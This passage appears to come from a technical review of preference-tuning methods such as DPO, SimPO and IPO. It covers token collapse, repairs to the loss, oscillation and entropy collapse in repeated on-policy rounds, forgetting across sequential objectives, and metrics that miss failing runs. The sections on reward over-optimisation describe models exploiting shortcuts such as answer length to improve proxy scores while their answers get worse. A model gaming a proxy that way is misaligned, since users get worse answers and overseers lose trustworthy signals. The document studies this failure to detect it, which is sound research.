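| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all weights | 9 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 9 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, all weights | 3 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, all weights | 9 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
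| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 9 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, so the reference model alone does not explain why DPO avoids it. Li and colleagues attribute this to DPO's small stopping margin. Within the per-token loss, the stopping margin predicts the outcome well, since the model collapsed onto one token only when the margin exceeded the pretrained model's typical preference for its most likely token.

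Two other results suggest that the stopping margin isn't the whole explanation. SimPO's stopping margin is only 2.4 nats, yet two SimPO runs collapsed after nine passes. The margin limits the gap between answers, but the shared shift can keep growing with little effect on that gap. For DPO, Li and colleagues lowered beta as far as 0.0003, which by their formula gives a stopping margin of about 92 nats, and the dose still never reached the threshold of 1. Summing over tokens therefore seems to protect DPO in some further way.

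The per-token loss at this beta is also an extreme setting. The loss comes from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023), whose method is unrelated to Guo and colleagues' PRO. The published version doesn't shrink the scores with a small beta, so its stopping margin is about 5 nats. It also adds a supervised term on the best answer. However, the SimPO settings in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* give a stopping margin of 55 nats per token, and those models still solved many mathematics problems, so a large margin does not always cause collapse.

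### Which starting models collapse

Li and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with 17 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training some for up to six times as long as the original run. Fourteen collapsed, six of them within the original 504 updates. Those six included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the only model labelled as instruction-tuned.

The paper counts a run as collapsed if most of its samples degenerate, or if a single token receives most of the probability that other tokens lost on rejected answers. Llama-3.1-8B met the second criterion, although the repetition test flagged only 18% of its samples. Some of this damage is hard to see because the token takes over only after the answer ends, or because the text keeps changing form. In two of the 14 models, no single token became dominant. Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of "collision", and Gemma-2-9B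 through forms of "crash".

Of the three models that did not collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B had the longest training run. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B were trained for half as long, and 39% of Phi-3-mini's samples already repeated "speed".

Starting from a model that has already learned to follow instructions seems to help SimPO avoid collapse. Li and colleagues started from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that SimPO's developers released and used the developers' recommended settings. The model did not collapse even after nine passes, and no token's dose reached 0.4. However, the shared shift was more than twice as long in the nine-pass run as in the three-pass run.

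The difference may come from the amount of training rather than the starting model. The nine-pass run from the fine-tuned model made 1,107 updates, with batches of 128 pairs and a peak learning rate of 0.0000006. The nine-pass runs from pretrained models made about 4,400 updates, with batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of 0.000001. Measured as updates multiplied by learning rate, the fine-tuned model received about a seventh as much training as the pretrained models did in those runs. It also received less than half as much as in the three-pass runs that trained all the weights of pretrained models, and those runs stayed below the threshold too.

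Li and colleagues found that the onset of collapse depends on the learning rate summed over training, at least when the per-token loss updates all the weights. They used two earlier runs to predict that a third would collapse between updates 200 and 300, and it collapsed at update 250. They also measured the fine-tuned model's resistance to collapse. The lead that a candidate token had to overcome grew by at most 22% after fine-tuning, and the shift from a collapsed Llama-3.1 model still reached a dose of 1.12 when they added it to the fine-tuned model, so by their measure fine-tuning should delay collapse rather than prevent it.

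Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. They attribute its stability to a small learning rate, data from many domains and the general robustness of language models. Nine passes over the data at a higher learning rate remove some of that protection.

### How the data affect the winning token

The same Llama-2 model collapsed onto "textt" when trained on the driving lists and onto "Conf" when trained on UltraFeedback. "Conf" is an ordinary token, so collapse doesn't require a rare token with an unusually long output vector. Each result was the same across three random seeds, so the choice of token is not random. The token also depends on the training method, since the model collapsed onto a bare space when Li and colleagues updated all the weights on UltraFeedback instead of a small adapter.

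Most of the single tokens that won on the driving lists never occur in the training data, though "collision", "crash" and "speed" clearly reflect its subject. Tsukada Lab, the research group behind an earlier driving model trained on such lists, says the rejected answers include aggressive, inattentive and overcautious actions. That model had 83.6% fewer collisions with infrastructure in a simulator, so ranked driving data can also produce a useful model.

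Li and colleagues tested only two datasets and used a single seed for most settings other than the two main ones. A narrow dataset might make it easier for one shift to work for every prompt, but collapse occurred on UltraFeedback, so varied data alone is not enough to prevent it.

### Samples of unrelated words

SimPO damaged Llama-2 well before its output collapsed onto a single token. After three passes, only 0.7% of samples were repetitive or nearly empty, but the reward model scored the pretrained model's answer higher 93% of the time. The samples had become strings of unrelated words. Li and colleagues call this diffuse degradation, because the lost probability spreads over thousands of unlikely tokens instead of going to one.

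The shared shift doesn't explain this kind of damage. When Li and colleagues added only SimPO's shift to the pretrained model, the samples had a negative log-likelihood of roughly 0.6 nats per token under the original pretrained model, about the same as that model's usual text. For samples from the SimPO-trained models, it was 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token. The lack of earlier instruction tuning can't be the only cause, since DPO improved the same pretrained model.

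A small stopping margin did not prevent this failure. The per-token loss also produced unrelated words when beta was 10, which gives a stopping margin of 0.5 nats, close to DPO's 0.3. Averaging over tokens may therefore be the cause, but no experiment has tested this separately.

The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B also deteriorated when SimPO training continued. Between three and nine passes, its win rate dropped from 63% to 34% while its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75%. The negative log-probability of its samples under the original fine-tuned model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token, so a typical token's probability fell from about 26% to 2%. None of the samples after nine passes counted as repetitive or nearly empty.

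### Repairs that leave the winning token in place

Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a likelihood term to counter "probability collapse" in driving models, in Li, Thompson and colleagues' *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization*. *ECHO* tests such a term, DPO-Positive and N-DPO by adding each to the ranking loss on the driving lists.

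N-DPO comes from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. With $\bar\pi$ as an answer's probability per token, averaged geometrically, its extra penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

The penalty keeps the two answers' total probability near its original value. If both start at 0.4, the model can raise the chosen answer to 0.7 and lower the rejected one to 0.1 without penalty. N-DPO works well in the setting it was designed for. After one pass over UltraFeedback, it kept the chosen answers' likelihood roughly stable in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached a length-corrected win rate of 25.0%, against 21.7% for DPO. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens with very large drops account for much of DPO's displacement, and that their penalty mainly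 reduces those drops.

None of the three repairs removed the winning token from Llama-2 after nine passes over the driving lists. The second column shows how much of the probability that other tokens lost on rejected answers went to the token that gained the most.

| Added to the ranking loss | Share going to one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO penalty | 78% | 18% |
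| DPO-Positive penalty | 81% | 24% |
| Likelihood term and control of the shift | 20% | 6–12% |

All three repairs concern the probabilities of answers, and none limits what replaces a rejected answer. The likelihood term kept visible text almost free of repetition and produced fewer degenerate samples than the method that controlled the shift. But Li and colleagues found that when a likelihood term prevents an immediate collapse, the winning token can move to positions after the end of the answer, where the term has no effect. This may do little harm if the model reliably stops after its answer.

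Penalising the overall size of the raw scores did not work either. The strongest penalty reduced their scale by a factor of 2.5, but 65% to 66% of the lost probability still went to one token.

### Penalising the shift itself

The repair that worked combines the likelihood term with two controls on the shift. It hides the shift when scoring rejected answers, as in the second causal test, and it penalises either the shift's length or the largest bonus the shift gives to any token, or both. Li and colleagues tested this repair on four models, each at or beyond the point where it had collapsed without the repair.

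| Model | Passes | Share going to one token | Degenerate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 20% | 6–12% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 13% | 7% |

In each model, the token that gained the most was now an ordinary one, such as a full stop. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs stayed between 94% and 96%.

At 18 passes, the problem partly returned. In two OLMo models trained with penalties on both the shift's length and its largest bonus, about half of the lost probability went to punctuation and tokens that end the text too early. A further penalty on position-specific changes fixed this in OLMo-3 but not in OLMo-2, whose samples began to cycle through related words. Li and colleagues tuned the penalties on the driving data, so other datasets may need different strengths.

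Preventing collapse alone does not produce good answers. On UltraFeedback, hiding the shift and penalising its largest bonus, without a likelihood term, gave win rates of only 15% to 17% according to two reward models. Adding a likelihood term raised them to 65% and 66%, but the likelihood term reached 64% without controlling the shift. Plain DPO reached 65% to 68%. For ordinary pairs, these results give little reason to use the more complicated method.

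A better reason to train on ranked lists is that they can teach a model which mistakes are worse. On unseen driving lists, models trained on all four answers correctly ordered 82% to 92% of the pairs of rejected answers. Models trained only on pairs correctly ordered 17% to 27%, well below chance. This advantage remained when the shift was controlled, but it was absent on UltraFeedback.

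## Training on the model's own samples and in repeated rounds

Training on a fixed set of preference pairs cannot penalise an answer that the set doesn't contain. For example, most of the tokens that came to dominate the output of the collapsed driving models appeared in none of the rejected answers. Fresh samples from those models would have been full of such tokens, and once some samples contained fewer of them than others, a judge could have marked down the samples with more.

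On-policy preference tuning usually runs in rounds. In each round, the current model writes answers, a judge labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. This corrects some errors that fixed data cannot reveal. But each round also affects the next round's data, and sometimes its reference model, which can make the model swing between answers or settle on a single one.

### What fresh samples add

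In the toy example of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a model that gave three answers 6%, 2% and 92% of the time had an optimal IPO loss, because judges had compared only the first two. If this model generated the pairs itself, about 85% of them would contain the third answer twice and provide no training signal, but about 15% would compare it with one of the others. If judges preferred the other answer in those pairs, the next update would make the third answer less likely.

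Training on the model's own samples corrects only errors that the model makes often enough to appear in a sample and that the judge recognises. It also doesn't make the labels informative. Razin and colleagues sampled their refusal pairs from the models themselves, and training on those pairs still made the models refuse less often.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how much data fresh samples can save. Their coverage number $C$ is large when the sampling model rarely writes the kinds of answers the ideal model would write. To come within an error of $\varepsilon$ of the ideal model, a learner that uses only samples from the starting model needs roughly $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. With new samples in every round, DPO needs roughly the larger of $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ limits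 how far the ideal model can be from the starting model. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then, ignoring constants, new samples reduce the number of pairs needed from a million to about 39,000, spread over four rounds. DPO needs fewer pairs because the first round brings the model closer to the ideal, so the second batch contains more of the answers the ideal model would write.

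The proof assumes a simple model class and judges who follow Bradley-Terry exactly. It also requires a first batch of at least about $C$ pairs, and $C$ is large when the starting model almost never writes a good answer, so such a model gains little from training on its own samples. Pairs written by better models may have much better coverage.

### Which models learn more from their own answers

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) credit Tajwar and colleagues (2024) with showing that methods with on-policy sampling generally do better, but their own experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the starting model. They ran two rounds of DPO on each model, using either the answers in UltraFeedback or new answers from the model itself. The ranking model PairRM labelled the pairs in both cases. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval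 2.

| First round, second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own answers, UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own answers, own answers | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

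Llama did best when trained on its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr needed a round on UltraFeedback first, after which training on its own answers added 12.5 points. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did slightly better with UltraFeedback every time.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers and later needs good ones. But varied answers also tend to differ more in quality, so a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected answers could equally explain the first-round result. In the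 second round, Zephyr's own answers helped more than Llama's, even though Llama was probably still the better model, so on-policy data may have some benefit besides quality.

They propose a simple test before each round. A judge compares the model's own answers with the static ones for the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. The test picked the better data in 14 of the 15 comparisons under DPO, although several differences were below one point. The choice between APO-zero and APO-down depends on much the same comparison.

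Switching data between rounds can also lower the win rate under a different loss. With SLiC-HF, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% after a round on UltraFeedback to 12.7% after a second round on its own answers. DPO reached 40.6% with the same sequence of data sources. Sun and colleagues do not explain the drop with SLiC-HF.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier reports that too much on-policy data can make training unstable. Online training also requires a judge to label new answers throughout the run. Pan and colleagues describe a compromise that reduces this work by sampling one batch from the model before training and mixing it with existing off-policy pairs.

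### An output format that offline DPO did not keep

A strict output format makes it easy to count answers that the preference pairs don't cover. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into settings for an audio equaliser. Each model had to write exactly two coordinates in square brackets. The researchers used about 90,000 user choices to determine how good each setting was. They expected offline DPO to have trouble with the format because, as Xu and colleagues (2024) had pointed out, it ignores the probability of answers outside its pairs.

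Offline DPO used answers sampled once from the starting model, with malformed and low-scoring answers among the rejected ones. Online training used GRPO, with the lowest possible reward for every malformed answer. The table shows how often the trained models wrote valid coordinates for a type of request absent from the training data.

| Beta | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
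| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues interpret the low rates as format collapse caused by a low beta. The first row casts some doubt on this, because at a beta of zero the DPO loss is constant and training cannot change the model. The 0% may be the untrained model's rate with the short prompt they used, in which case some of the DPO runs failed to learn the format instead of forgetting it. A low beta also doesn't explain the 10% at a beta of 1.0. GRPO differs from DPO in its loss and its explicit penalty as well as in its sampling, so we can't tell from the comparison whether fresh samples made the difference.

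A later experiment in the same study gives cleaner evidence that DPO can make a model worse at a format it has already learned. The researchers took ten GRPO-trained models, sampled answers from them again, added the best-known settings to the preferred answers and ran DPO with beta at 1.0. Format success fell in three of the ten, from 100% to 74%, from 100% to 78% and from 93% to 73%. It held steady or rose in the others, and the best model trained with both methods produced better settings than GRPO alone. Sampling from the model just before training therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the samples go out of date as the model changes.

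### What each round passes on

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens when a developer repeats IPO for many rounds. They assume that each round has unlimited labels and trains all the way to the optimum. The next model is then

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha \log \pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + k\,w_t(y) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The current model $\pi_t$ feeds into the next round in two ways:

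- It supplies a share $\alpha$ of the new reference model. At $\alpha = 0$ the reference is always the original one, and at $\alpha = 1$ each round uses the previous round's model.
- It writes a share $\lambda$ of the sampled answers, and a fixed source writes the rest. The term $w_t(y)$ is the chance that judges prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from this mixture.

The constant $k$ sets how hard each round pushes. It equals $1/\tau$ in the IPO formula given earlier, and corresponds to one divided by beta in DPO, so a small DPO beta means a large $k$. (Chen, He and colleagues call this constant beta.)

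With only two answers, A and B, the update is simple enough to follow by hand. If judges prefer A with probability $p$, the difference between the two values of $w_t$ is always $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, whoever wrote the samples. The gap $g$ between the log-probabilities of A and B therefore changes as

$$g_{t+1} = \alpha g_t + (1-\alpha)g_{\text{ref}} + k\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A, $k$ is 5 and the original model gives each answer half the time. Each round then adds a push of 5 × 0.2 = 1 nat. The table shows how often the model gives answer A.

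| After round | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 85.2% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 87.4% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| Limit | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.995% | 100% |

The same 30% of judges prefer B in every round. With a fixed reference, the later rounds have no effect. When the reference follows the model, each round adds its push to what remains of the earlier ones, and the total approaches the single push divided by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the total grows without limit, so B eventually disappears.

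Kim and colleagues find the same compounding in REBEL, an online method that penalises drift from the previous round's model. The optimum after $K$ rounds is the same as after one round with beta divided by $K$. Ten rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one round at 0.01, even though the drift in each round looks small. They recommend measuring drift from the original model, or subtracting from each new reward what the model has already learned.

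### When the model settles on one answer

The on-policy share $\lambda$ cancels out when there are only two possible answers but matters when there are more. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and prefer either of them to a bad answer C 99% of the time. Comparisons with C cannot separate A from B because both beat it equally often. If the sampler writes all three equally often, A's chance of winning against a sampled answer is 13 percentage points higher than B's. Once the model has stopped writing C, the difference is 20 points. Sampling from an improved model therefore makes the next update push A and B further apart, which helps to separate good answers from slightly better ones but also reduces variety.

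Chen, He and colleagues prove that when judges' preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking and the reference fully tracks the model, the model's entropy collapses and it gives only the top-ranked answer. With $\alpha$ below 1, every answer keeps some probability, but the model comes arbitrarily close to giving a single answer as $k/(1-\alpha)$ grows. Their bound for IPO also multiplies this ratio by $\lambda$, which doesn't follow from the update rule.

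They add that a more varied original model cannot prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds. That seems right only for $\alpha = 1$. Otherwise each update adds back part of the original gap, and the full gap remains in the limit. In the two-answer example with $\alpha = 0.9$, an original model that favoured B by 10 nats would end up giving each answer a probability of 50%.

### When the model oscillates

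Oscillation requires preferences that form a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When the model mostly writes A, most comparisons are against A, so C wins most often and gains probability. Once the model mostly writes C, B wins most often, and once it mostly writes B, A wins most often.

For three answers that start out equally likely, with each one beating the next with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+a$, the model oscillates if

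$$\text{IPO: } \alpha^2 + \frac{a^2k^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1 \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2k^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

DPO is more sensitive than IPO because it turns win rates into log-odds, which change four times as fast as win rates near 50%. With 70% preferences, $k$ at 10 and a fixed reference, IPO oscillates once the current model generates more than 87% of the samples, while DPO at the matching beta of 0.1 oscillates from 22%. Real runs stop long before the optimum, so they should tolerate a larger share of the current model's samples than these figures suggest.

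For any set of preferences, IPO is certain to settle down if

$$\alpha + \frac{k\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \rVert < 1$$

where $P$ is the table of win rates and the double bars denote its largest stretching factor (the spectral norm) after subtracting ½ from every entry. A developer can satisfy this condition by pushing less hard in each round, mixing in samples from a fixed source, or keeping more of the original reference. With the same cycle and $k$ at 5, fully on-policy training satisfies it only if $\alpha$ is below 0.13. If a fixed source writes half of the samples, $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.57. The condition is cautious, since fully on-policy training would start to oscillate only at about 0.82.

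Training can settle and still lose almost all variety. The two-answer example with $\alpha$ at 0.9 satisfies the condition when the model generates 10% of the samples, yet it settles at 99.995% for A. For training to settle and keep variety, $k/(1-\alpha)$ must also stay small.

Chen, He and colleagues tested the formulas on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $k\lambda$ produced stronger oscillation in the cyclic cases and lower entropy in the consistently ranked ones. The researchers calculated these results with four answers per prompt and did not train a language model. Entropy collapse looks like the more common danger, since only 118 of about 7,500 prompts had cyclic preferences, and the researchers had made cycles possible by picking a random quality for each comparison.

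### Two preference objectives in sequence

Developers also repeat preference tuning to add a new objective, such as safety after helpfulness. The second stage usually takes the first stage's model as its reference, and its loss doesn't include the earlier pairs. To test how much of the first objective survives, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders, using LoRA and a beta of 0.3. The table shows the model's results on held-out pairs for the first objective before and after the second stage. Both measures compare the tuned model with the original, so a reward accuracy of 50% means it has learned no net preference.

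| Dataset | Order | Margin, first objective | Reward accuracy, first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH | helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbose, then coherent | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherent, then verbose | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
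| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, then honest | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honest, then instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH, the two objectives conflicted from the start, as training for harmlessness alone cut reward accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%. On UltraFeedback, training for instruction-following alone raised reward accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, so the second stage mostly reinforced what the model had already learned. The harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF often contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and the strong preference learned from them survived later training on helpfulness. When harmlessness came second, the average margin for helpfulness doubled while reward accuracy fell by ten points, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses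 on many others.

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH, the largest losses were on the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently, not on preferences it had barely learned. On UltraFeedback, the most confidently ranked pairs gained the most.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second objective directly opposed the first. The gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028, so the researchers suggest that indirect drift is a more likely cause. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge. The adapters have 84 million parameters, and random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, so a cosine of −0.007, though small, may not be negligible when it persists over hundreds of updates.

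The differences between datasets may also partly reflect the amount of training. The UltraFeedback stages had 875 updates each, compared with about 281 for HH and 58 to 69 for HelpSteer2. Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed. They also scored fixed pairs without generating text, so the gains on UltraFeedback don't show that the model's own answers became more honest.

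## Measurements that reveal a failing run

The loss, reward accuracy and margin of a preference-tuning run can all improve while the model's answers get worse. All three depend on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, so they hardly change when both answers lose the same amount of probability. They also describe answers from a fixed dataset, which the model may never write, and they improve when the model learns a shortcut such as length. A developer has to look at absolute probabilities and the model's own text to catch a failing run.

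### High accuracy on pairs, worse answers

Near-perfect accuracy on preference pairs can be weak evidence that a run is succeeding. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to make a Cantonese model write out its reasoning again after SFT had shortened or removed it. By step 100 of the 8-billion-parameter run, validation accuracy had reached 98.5%, but in 88.1% of the pairs only one answer contained a block of reasoning. If that was always the chosen answer, a rule that picks the answer with the block and otherwise guesses would be right 94% of the time. The training restored the block but recovered only part of the benchmark performance lost during SFT. Accuracy was also much the same in this run and a larger one, whereas the separate rewards of the chosen and rejected answers differed between the two.

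Li and colleagues, who traced collapse onto a single token to a shared shift in the hidden states, compared ranking accuracy with answer quality more systematically. They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback in 17 different ways and had each model answer 300 held-out prompts. Two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, then compared these answers with the untuned model's. Runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78 under Skywork and −0.79 under ArmoRM. The table shows five of the runs. For comparison, the untuned model ranked 60% of the pairs correctly.

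| Training | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate, Skywork | Win rate, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63% | 68% | 67% |
| Per-token ranking with a likelihood term | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Per-token ranking, all weights | 70% | 24% | 45% |
| SimPO | 67% | 7% | 3% |
| SimPO, all weights, nine passes | 76% | 7% | 4% |

Much of this correlation comes from a gap between two groups of runs. Six runs won at least 52% of comparisons under Skywork and ranked 63% to 66% of pairs correctly. The other eleven won at most 26% and ranked 67% to 76% correctly, and among them the correlation is only about −0.3. The result is therefore good evidence against using ranking accuracy to compare losses, but weaker evidence against using it to compare checkpoints within one run. The Pythia run in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* is better evidence about checkpoints, because its ranking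 accuracy kept rising after its win rate had started to fall.

Online training shows the reverse pattern. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained on fixed pairs classified 60% to 70% of preference pairs correctly, far more than models trained on fresh samples with the same loss did. But the models trained on fresh samples wrote better answers.

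*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. Ranking accuracy counts every pair in the dataset equally, even if the model would almost never write either answer. The paper proves that only a form of win rate accounts for both what people prefer and how often the model writes each answer.

### Answer quality peaks while the loss still improves

To study what happens when RLHF optimises too far against an imperfect reward model, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measured how its score changed as they optimised against the imperfect one. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO over-optimises in much the same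 way.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the models drifted further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. With a small beta, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO degraded least, with little or no over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters.

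A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fits these win rates fairly well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Developers also can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop, because estimating $a$ and $b$ reliably requires runs that have already passed the peak.

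Neither the loss nor the reward accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size. For IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together across all runs, but only because larger models did better on both.

A falling probability for the chosen answers didn't indicate failure either. Suppose SFT has taught the reference model to write answers distributed just like the chosen ones. The average of the chosen answers' log-ratio, $\rho_w$, is then

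$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_w] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This cannot be positive, so the average has to fall as soon as the model changes. In the experiments, win rates at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and dropped only after that likelihood had fallen further. The argument doesn't apply directly to off-policy data, where the reference model would rarely have written the chosen answers.

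Adding the length penalty from R-DPO did not prevent over-optimisation, so length is not the only feature that models exploit. These experiments used small models and mostly one summarisation dataset, although Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma2-2B and with the HH conversations.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also found that the loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was worse than the one with the highest win rate. Their method trains several small adapters on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all the adapters give a fairly high probability. It improved on DPO in models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

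The cause is less settled. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesises that offline methods over-optimise because they limit drift only on the fixed preference pairs. This would fit the shift of probability to answers outside the dataset.

### Entropy over the ten likeliest tokens

An outside judge can find the peak in quality, but running one at every checkpoint is expensive. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for warning signs in the model's token probabilities instead. They trained two of Cohere's instruction-tuned Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using data from UltraFeedback and a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They tested DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops pushing two answers apart once their gap reaches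 a set size, with six settings of each and one pass over the data. A private reward model scored the trained models' answers to 433 prompts against those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they converted the score differences into win probabilities.

The best checkpoints gave the chosen answers a moderate likelihood. On UltraFeedback, DPO and IPO runs with very wide gaps between chosen and rejected answers got worse after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the training pass. Answer length had no significant correlation with the chosen answers' likelihood, so length does not explain the pattern.

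A higher likelihood was associated with better scores on two trivia tests. The scoring rule favours short answers. For example, on a question about where Dakar is, "Senegal" earned full marks, while a correct full sentence earned 8.7%. But the trend remained when GPT-4o judged the answers.

Their main warning sign is the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

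Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose and then fell, and it often began to fall when win probability peaked. Shi and colleagues attribute this to what happens to the tokens of the chosen answers. An invented example with three tokens illustrates their explanation.

| Stage | Token in the chosen answer | Token A | Token B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 bits |
| Later | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.37 bits |
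| Too far | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.92 bits |

At first the chosen answer's token is the most likely one, so lowering its probability makes the distribution more even, and the model writes more varied text. Once the token has become much less likely than the alternatives, another token dominates and the entropy drops. The first and last rows have almost the same entropy, so a developer needs to see the trend, preferably alongside the chosen answer's log-probability.

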